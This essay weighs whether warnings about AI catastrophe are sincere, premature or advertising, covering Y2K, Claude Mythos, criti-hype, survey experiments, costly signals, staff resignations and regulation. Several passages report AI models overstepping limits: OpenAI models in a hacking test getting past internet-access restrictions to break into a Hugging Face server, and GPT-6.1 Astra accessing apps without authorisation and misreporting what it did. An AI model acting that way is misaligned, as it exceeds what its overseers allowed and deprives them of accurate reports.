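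This defence has a weakness, because people who avoid being wrong by never giving a date or a probability can't earn trust by being right. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to predict when disaster will come, and listeners are entitled to be suspicious of a danger that he can postpone for ever. The defender who searched Twitter accepts that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has emerged by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

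### When a precaution works

Before 2000, many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail. Programmers spent more than a decade on repairs, governments spent billions, and Russia and the United States cooperated to stop faults in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war. New Year's Day 2000 passed quietly, and the Y2K bug became a standard example of a baseless panic.

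1 January 2000 would have passed quietly whether the Y2K repairs had worked or been unnecessary. Telling which requires a comparison with places that did less. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less and had few failures. Defenders of the repairs usually reply that those countries relied less on old programs and benefited from software that others had already repaired. The size of the danger is therefore still arguable, but the bug was certainly real, since programmers could see it in the code.

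The Y2K comparison helps people who warn about AI less than they might hope. The Y2K bug had a fixed date and a known repair, and by late 1999 governments were fairly confident that they had dealt with it. Nobody has an agreed method for keeping a very capable AI under control. The comparison also applies only to warnings that people acted on. No lab paused in 2023, so a pause can't have prevented any harm. OpenAI did delay the full release of GPT-2, but the feared harm still didn't come after the model was released.

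Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a closer parallel. In April 2026 the company declined to release the model publicly because it was so good at hacking, and instead gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic released it with safeguards about two months later. Dario Amodei later said the company had held it back for four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *"I take responsibility"*, presumably counting from before the announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that the world hadn't ended and that some of the same people had announced GPT-2, and he summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release."

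Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic could show that its model, Claude Mythos, was dangerous. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two by its predecessor. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found it succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, though against weak defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as marketing, but that most agreed AI hacking had become dangerous.

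If the organisations with early access fixed the worst flaws in those months, the precaution was part of the reason for the quiet that Marcus mocked. Outsiders can't easily tell how many they fixed.

### What overselling costs

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues more broadly that people who shouted that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says they gave AI companies free publicity, helped them get rich on a promise the companies haven't kept, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain how Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, reacted when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. Hegseth gave the contract to OpenAI. Marcus also fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

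These two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a government that wants AI because it believed the warnings isn't discounting them. Both could be true if people believe first and become disillusioned later, as the buyers of expert systems did, but Hegseth's eagerness suggests that the disillusionment hasn't started. Marcus also offers no evidence that Hegseth was listening to safety campaigners rather than to the companies.

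He mainly disputes the date and accepts a good part of the danger warnings. In 2025 he wrote that forecasts of AGI in two or three years didn't "pass the sniff test", but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years isn't a lot of time. Some of his reasons for doubting the dates have held up poorly. He wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models truly acted without human intervention, but within a year Mythos was finding decades-old software flaws by itself. The campaigners may have oversold AI less than he thought, though AGI hasn't arrived.

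### Which warnings failed

| Warning | Date or condition | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make radiologists obsolete (2016) | By 2021 | Wrong |
| People could misuse GPT-2 (2019) | No date; OpenAI to review in six months | Unnecessary for that model, early for later ones |
| Labs should pause after GPT-4 (2023) | Until the risks are manageable | Conditional; premature if it was about the next few models |
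| Strict rules above 10^23 operations (2023) | If models are seriously misaligned | Conditional; threshold far too low |
| AI poses a risk of extinction (2023) | None | Untested |
| AI could take half of entry-level office jobs (2025) | By 2030 | Untested |
| Mythos is dangerous in hackers' hands (2026) | Until flaws are repaired and safeguards ready | Danger real, size disputed |
| AI could kill everyone (Coxon, 2026) | By 2030 | Untested |

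The forecasts that failed outright were about jobs, and they look like the enthusiasts' promises. The others should be judged separately, and their record is mixed because forecasters more than once set the level at which AI becomes dangerous too low. Being untested doesn't count in a forecast's favor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

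The newest warnings may stay untested for a long time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said in November that the gap between AI's power and people's control of it was widening dangerously fast. Some employees doubt that their companies' unreleased models will ever be safe to release. If the companies agree and never release those models, the public will see no harm from them, just as it would if the employees were wrong.

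## Whether warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising

The third premise of the cry-wolf argument is that today's claims come largely from people who profit from them. The profit motive is plain in claims that AGI is near, because a chief executive who says it is three years away is promoting a product. Warnings of danger are harder to explain this way. Most industries pay lobbyists to prevent limits on themselves, but VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed limits on their own industry within hours of one another on 30 November 2026.

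Critics often explain this as criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech who studies technology and society, coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about people who criticise technology, in a post titled "You're Doing it Wrong". When Vice interviewed him for a podcast, the host admitted that its own technology reporters were often fond of criti-hype. In Vinsel's sense, a journalist who owns no shares can be guilty of it. Jones uses the word for exaggerated self-criticism that companies use to promote their power. Both senses assume that the danger is exaggerated, so calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that the warning is wrong.

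Critics of these warnings accuse AI companies of three things: advertising AI's power by stressing its danger, distracting the public from present harms, and seeking regulation that would shut out rivals. A company could be guilty of only one of these.

### What the companies stand to gain

When Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 18 November it priced them at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It had proposed a range of $70 to $78 (The New Indian Express, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The sale initially raised more than $81.3 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). SpaceX had initially raised $75 billion in June, though its total reached $85.7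 billion after its banks took up their option on extra shares. Serazio wrote in October that OpenAI was also considering a trillion-dollar offering.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, lists more of Anthropic's interests in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He notes that the company was ahead in the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters running, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. A market of that size makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work, so anyone who believes that AGI is near has a reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares.

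It is much less clear that warnings of extinction raise AI companies' valuations. Richard Seymour says they haven't hurt valuations, and cites internal reports of a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic in September. Two months later the company's value had risen by half. But by then it was also selling more powerful models, and the share sale fell short of the $2 trillion valuation some people had talked of in September. Anthropic's shares now have a public price, so outsiders can check whether it rises when the company's executives issue a warning, though other news will make the effect hard to isolate.

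### Danger as a sign of power

Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, answers that even sincere warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. AI is extremely expensive to build, and investors will pay for it only if they think it is extraordinarily powerful. He argues that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can also handle work emails.

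Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about rogue AI bring press coverage and impress potential investors. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said in a briefing that describing AI models as if they had human abilities makes them look more autonomous and powerful than they are, and called this a marketing ploy (SMC Spain, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative*, 2026).

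*The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), first published in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), gives the most developed version of the argument that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising. Researchers say that a model has a goal when this makes its behaviour easier to predict, just as one might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. Seymour accepts this as shorthand. But he says that warnings of extinction then treat the goal as something real inside the machine, which could produce further goals such as avoiding being switched off. He thinks that criti-hype depends on readers not noticing this shift from shorthand to literal claim.

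Seymour's example is an incident from July. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that somebody had broken into its internal data. OpenAI then admitted that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual refusals for the test. The models had worked out that a Hugging Face server held the answers, so they got around the limits on their internet access and broke into it. Seymour thinks the models didn't go rogue, because they did what OpenAI had told them to do. He thinks OpenAI was careless and can't have been unhappy with the coverage.

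His account of the carelessness is convincing, but "did what they were told" isn't quite right. OpenAI had asked the models to solve the tasks but had restricted their internet access, and they got past the restrictions to solve them. Whether the models really had goals makes no difference to Hugging Face, whose server they broke into. If this was advertising, it was unusual, because OpenAI admitted responsibility only after Hugging Face had reported the break-in.

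Serazio's own research also fits his theory awkwardly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In paid advertising, then, the companies seem to talk about book clubs and fan letters instead of extinction. The commercials may be for consumers and the warnings for investors who want to hear about power. But then the claim is only about investors, and neither he nor Marx shows that any investor paid more because of a warning.

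Companies have also tried to keep critics quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He later started a non-profit that warns about AI. A company that wanted its researchers to spread fear would have had little reason to ask for such an agreement. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), OpenAI's agreements suggest that it wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, rather than use warnings of catastrophe to distract from the others.

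### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Ball calls fantasies of apocalypse a distraction in the title of his essay. Among critics who point to present harms, Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the AI companies, while Jones suspects the companies of covering up harms such as copyright theft.

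Critics who call warnings of catastrophe advertising need to establish more than they usually try to. *Examining Popular Arguments* asks three questions about each supposed effect of the warnings, such as a rise in investment: whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harm. Investment in AI did rise after 2022. But a simpler explanation than talk of extinction is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the investment then made other people worry about extinction.

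Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the accusation in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Most of the 10,800 participants were American and the rest were British. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned them to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

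If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, participants who read extinction headlines should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than the control group did. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will seem to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They made the third experiment the largest, partly to check earlier results, and there the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

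The headlines did raise people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the third experiment, people still thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the catastrophic ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop caring about bias or jobs. But each participant read a handful of headlines once, and the rating scales let them express concern about every risk. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time, so an editor or a minister may have to choose between the two kinds of harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly notes that the result leaves open how institutions set agendas and spend money. Researchers could test whether warnings affect these choices by giving participants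 a fixed budget to divide between the two kinds of harm, or by counting how many bills and research grants dealt with each before and after a prominent warning.

The same kind of experiment could test Serazio's idea. If warnings of danger advertise AI's power, people who have just read that AI might kill everyone should also think it more capable of doing useful things. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate AI's benefits, but their article focuses on distraction.

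### Rules that only giants can afford

David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. When Dario Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November, Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that big companies can absorb and small ones can't.

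Suppose complying with the rules costs $20 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year in July, would hardly notice. A start-up with annual sales of $10 million would have to spend twice that. The rules would protect the two big companies from competition, even if nobody had intended that and the rules also made AI safer.

This depends on which companies the law covers. A law could easily exempt a small firm that adapts somebody else's model for an accounting department, since that firm isn't building a frontier model. But safety campaigners also worry about small models, because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards. If campaigners persuaded lawmakers to extend the rules to those models, the start-ups would face the costs Sacks describes.

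The word "capture" usually refers to something that happens after a law is passed. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major American airline in forty years. The column attributes this to the existing airlines having taken control of their regulators. That does not show that flying was safe, because an industry can take over the regulation of a real danger as easily as that of an imaginary one.

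Sacks made more precise objections in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies that they could slow down if they wanted to. He wrote that the simplest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to, and he objected to two things he thought they wanted in return. One was an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them form a cartel. The other was a government approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that a company must pay for the harm its products cause.

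The liability objection seems to me the most useful form of the accusation, because anyone can check it by reading a bill. A company that sincerely feared its own product would not need a law protecting it from lawsuits. López de Mántaras, from the opposite political direction, similarly suspects that the warnings are partly an attempt to shirk responsibility. The European Union has already partly settled the liability question. From 9 December 2026 it will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

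If the warnings were meant to win friendly regulation, they haven't worked so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and the White House had come to see the industry's leaders as a serious political liability. These outcomes don't show what the companies intended, since plans often fail.

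Control of AI could also become more concentrated without anyone planning it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April is an example, whatever the company's motives, because for about two months Anthropic chose who could use one of the most capable hacking tools in the world.

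### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who objected to the comparison with coffee, thinks all these accusations are clearly false. He gave three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026).

He argues first that experts who don't work for the companies are just as worried as those who do. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023.

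This is Alexander's best argument, and it makes the claim that the companies invented the fear very hard to believe. But "just as worried" goes too far. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, while the survey figure, as Alexander reports it, has no deadline and includes outcomes short of extinction. Alexander also doesn't compare the answers of company employees with those of academics. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to give his warnings, so he is better evidence of what insiders think once they are free to speak.

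Other outsiders are less alarmed. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, told the Spanish briefing that there was no basis for saying we are on the brink of an existential risk, though he was worried about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Dangerous capabilities in AI came joint fourth, with 21.6%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts take dangerous capabilities seriously, but no more so than several other harms.

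Outside researchers agree with company leaders about the danger much more than about the date. The median date in the 2023 survey was well over a decade later than the dates several company leaders give. The leaders may know something the academics don't, but they also have a much more obvious reason to give an early date than to say their product might kill people. The third premise therefore weakens claims that AGI is near more than it weakens warnings that AGI would be dangerous.

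Alexander next argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and the record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about competing companies neglecting safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking Hedley how the company could raise more money.

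Amodei's call for companies to slow down together predates Anthropic's share sale. This argument from timing works less well for Brockman. In November 2026 he and Sam Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but his attitude in 2017 makes it harder to attribute the memo to a lifelong conviction. He may have changed his mind because the models became more powerful.

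A long-held belief can also be good for business. Seymour accepts that the warnings go back many years, and says OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, so that somebody responsible would compete with DeepMind. On this view, conscientious people must build the technology before others do because it is dangerous. Investors and talented engineers may have preferred founders who talked like this. If so, the most successful companies would tend to have frightened leaders without anyone having planned it. Alexander refutes the claim that the leaders are pretending, which neither Serazio nor Seymour made.

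Finally, Alexander says that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. A company that announces that its product may kill its customers invites strict regulation, frightens off some of its staff and helps everyone who wants to shut it down. Such warnings do look foolish as advertising, and polls in which three-quarters of Americans distrust AI companies' leaders suggest that the warnings haven't made them popular. The warnings look less foolish as a way to get regulation that suits the market leader, because they only have to frighten legislators. Anthropic also sold its shares above the proposed range ten weeks after Coxon's post, so the warnings can't have hurt it much with investors.

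### If fear sold products

Defenders of the companies also argue that if fear sold AI, every AI company would use it, but some have dismissed such fears. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

The argument was stronger before September, when the four biggest AI companies set aside years of feuding and endorsed slower development. Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. By December Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, was saying that there was no way forward without regulation. Companies copy advertising that works, so one would expect roughly this agreement if fear sold products, but also if the danger had become more obvious to everyone building the models. The timing fits both explanations, since the companies changed their position after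 a summer of alarming incidents and after Coxon had drawn an enormous audience.

Companies can advertise in different ways. One car maker can advertise safety and another speed, and an AI company that talks about danger may be presenting itself as careful. LeCun's lack of worry shows only that a company can raise money without frightening people.

### Sincere and interested speakers

*The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), written two days after Coxon resigned, is as hostile to the industry as anything by Marx or Jones. But Karpf thinks the researchers mean what they say, though he adds that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He notes that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. People who learned to fear AI from the same few authors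 can all be sincere and all make the same mistake, so their numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. This shared influence doesn't explain the fears of Hinton and Bengio, or of half the researchers in a survey of 1,580.

People who stand to gain from a warning can still be right. Many of the programmers who warned about the Y2K bug in the 1990s stood to be paid for fixing it, but the bug did exist.

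LeCun also has a company to protect, and its investors would presumably prefer that he not be alarmed about AI. A listener who ignores Amodei because he has shares to sell should ignore LeCun for the same reason, and would then have to judge the danger from what the models can do.

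## Signals that cost the speaker something

Most people can't judge the danger from the models themselves, but they can look at what the people who warn of it have given up. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that his post was not a marketing stunt. Someone carrying out a stunt would have written the same thing, so his denial is almost no evidence. But he also left before he owned any Anthropic shares, which is harder to explain as marketing.

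### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. Suppose the right amount of preparation for AGI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and the listener thinks every amount equally likely. An expert knows the right amount but wants the listener to prepare 10 points more, perhaps because alarm brings the expert business. If the listener believed exact figures, an expert who knew the right amount was 40 would say 50. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the expert would start adding 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

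A vaguer message can still be believed. Suppose the expert says only "a little", which the listener takes to mean 0 to 30, or "a lot", meaning 30 to 100. The listener then prepares for the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. If the right amount of preparation is 20 and the expert wants 30, the expert truthfully says "a little", because 30 is closer to 15 than to 65. The more the expert wants to exaggerate, the less the listener can learn, and if the expert wants 25 points too much, the listener learns nothing. So an academic with a small stake in AI can still tell the public roughly how worried to be, but a chief executive who wants everyone to expect AGI soon, whatever the facts, can't.

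Michael Spence described one way to make a claim credible in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Every job applicant claims to be able, and employers can't see which ones are. But if able people find it easier to get a degree, a degree may be worth the effort for them and not for others, even if it teaches nothing useful. Employers can then treat the degree as a sign of ability.

A company that delays a dangerous model is in a similar position. Suppose it gains $300 million if people conclude that it is careful. A company that fears its model also expects to save $400 million by waiting, because it thinks an early release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it $4 billion. A company only pretending to be afraid expects to save nothing. The table shows each company's net gain from delaying, in millions of dollars.

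| Sales lost by delaying | Frightened company | Pretender | What a listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +500 | +100 | Nothing, since both delay |
| 500 | +200 | −200 | A company that delays is frightened |
| 800 | −100 | −500 | Nothing, since neither delays |

Delaying a model's release distinguishes frightened companies from pretenders only if the delay costs between $300 million and $700 million. If it costs less, pretenders will delay too. If it costs more, even frightened companies will release their models, so a release doesn't prove that nobody at the company was afraid.

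Lawyers have a related idea, the statement against interest. American federal courts normally exclude reports of what somebody said outside court. But if the speaker can't testify, they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's own money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon contains one statement that goes against the speaker's interests and one that may not. Serazio would say that a 10% chance of extinction advertises a powerful product. It is much harder to see how Anthropic gains when its head of alignment research says, weeks before a share sale, that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web pointed out that he is the person responsible for that work. A research leader might say this to get a bigger budget, but he could have said it in private.

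### Three resignations

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and employees get their first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Nobody has published what the shares would have been worth, though Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the first shares, and posted the same warning about ten days before Anthropic set the price of its shares, when reporters would have been paying even more attention. The hurry is also some evidence that the speaker expected the danger soon, since a person who expected it in 2060 could easily have waited until November.

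Coxon did gain fame. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views after two days, and he gave a round of interviews on the day he published it. But he could hardly have counted on this, since Sharma's post in February had drawn far fewer views. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could profit from them if fear helps sell AI. But he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and a slowdown would probably make the shares worth less.

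Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. Someone trying to make a resignation look dramatic wouldn't have admitted this, so it makes him more believable, but it also leaves him with less to report. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist whom Forlini quotes, complained that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on anything, because he revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that somebody who worked on these models is frightened, but it gives outsiders few new facts for deciding whether he should be.

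David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in early October is nearly the opposite case. He had led transparency work on the safety team. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning. After three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees, according to *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so he had probably already received a good part of his shares. News reports didn't say what leaving cost him. It was also easier for him to speak out because he was joining what *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Bloomberg, 2026) called "a growing chorus".

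Readers immediately raised the question of money, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. One proposed requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Others suspected guerrilla marketing for an OpenAI share sale. Robinson's defenders answered that accusations of hypocrisy will only silence more people, and that a warning isn't false just because its author can afford to give it.

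The disclosure rule is a good idea, because listeners need those numbers to judge how much conviction a resignation shows. The defenders are also right that the numbers don't affect whether the warning is true. Robinson's case relies less on his sincerity than Coxon's does, because he makes specific claims, such as that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. OpenAI could refute that by naming one. None of this shows when AGI will arrive, since bad safety procedures are a problem whether it is two years away or twenty.

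Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI in 2024 is still the clearest signal of the three, because the money he risked was tied only to his freedom to criticize the company. He could have kept his shares by promising not to disparage OpenAI, and someone with no criticism to make would have given up nothing by agreeing. Alexander says that refusing could have cost him $2 million, and *openai exodus*, a round-up of departures from the company, puts the shares at 85% of his family's net worth. The strength of the signal depends on the loss he risked when he refused, whatever happened to the shares afterwards.

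### A letter that was easy to sign

The letter that AI company employees published in July had many more signatures, 1,224 by the next day according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But each signature is weaker evidence, because the signers did not ask anyone to slow down. They asked only for the US government's help in developing tools to do so later.

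OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their leaders, which rarely puts a job at risk. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The rest didn't necessarily disagree, since many of them may not have been asked to sign.

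Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the text clause by clause and found it too soft. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that break into other companies' servers, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it because it brought in more signatures. It probably did, but it also made the signatures less informative, because people who fear extinction and people who want better computer security signed the same sentence. Crawford and Sobel's expert, who can say only "a lot", is similarly imprecise.

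The letter states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories were reporting their employers' belief and gave no date of their own. A few added personal statements that went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. An AI company's employee has no obvious commercial reason to write that.

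### A shelved model

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what users had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

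Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some weeks of sales of a model it expected to be much better at working without human help. But the company had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

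A company with no fear of catastrophe might well have made the same decision. An assistant that opens apps without permission and then gives a false account of what it did is a bad product, and the first large customer to lose data would complain. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear for humanity, but better evidence that the company's safety tests can stop a launch, which outsiders had reason to doubt after the break-in at Hugging Face.

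### Rules that would bind the proposer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws for the leading AI companies, including his own. The companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Audits burden small firms most, as Sacks complains, but the waiting period would affect the leader first, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait. By Karpf's account, that leader was Anthropic. A company that only wanted to hold back small competitors would have had no reason to include the waiting period, although Anthropic might also want to stop a rival from leaping ahead.

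A company sacrifices almost nothing by proposing a law until the law is likely to pass, and Congress had passed nothing. Anthropic could turn the proposal into a costly signal by observing the waiting period before it is required to. Instead it has moved away from such promises, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" hold that decision against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

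### Why the labs keep racing

The labs answer that stopping alone would achieve little, because other companies would build the same systems and the one that stopped would lose its customers and its influence over how the technology develops. The July signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. American labs and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China.

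Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. That describes companies that care only about winning. A company that really thinks the race might kill its own staff should prefer everyone stopping, itself included, to racing on alone. The two kinds of company behave alike while nobody else stops, so continued racing is poor evidence that the warnings are insincere. They would behave differently if their rivals agreed to a verifiable slowdown, but no such agreement exists yet.

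Competition is also a convenient answer, because a company that only pretends to be afraid can give it word for word. It excuses less than the labs sometimes imply. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in, so a company can at least stop briefly by itself. thezvi argues that each lab would benefit from moving more people and money into safety research even if no other lab did, and that all of them spend far too little on it. If that is right, competition explains why a frightened company keeps building, but not why it leaves so much safety work undone.

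Axios describes the construction of data centres as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI. Spending on that scale is a costly signal that the spenders expect AI to become much more useful, which lends some support to the claim that AGI is near. The signal is weaker than it looks, because a data centre could pay for itself by running good programming tools, without AGI, and some of the spenders are risking other people's money. The spending does not support the claim that AGI would be dangerous, because people who sincerely believed that would show restraint.

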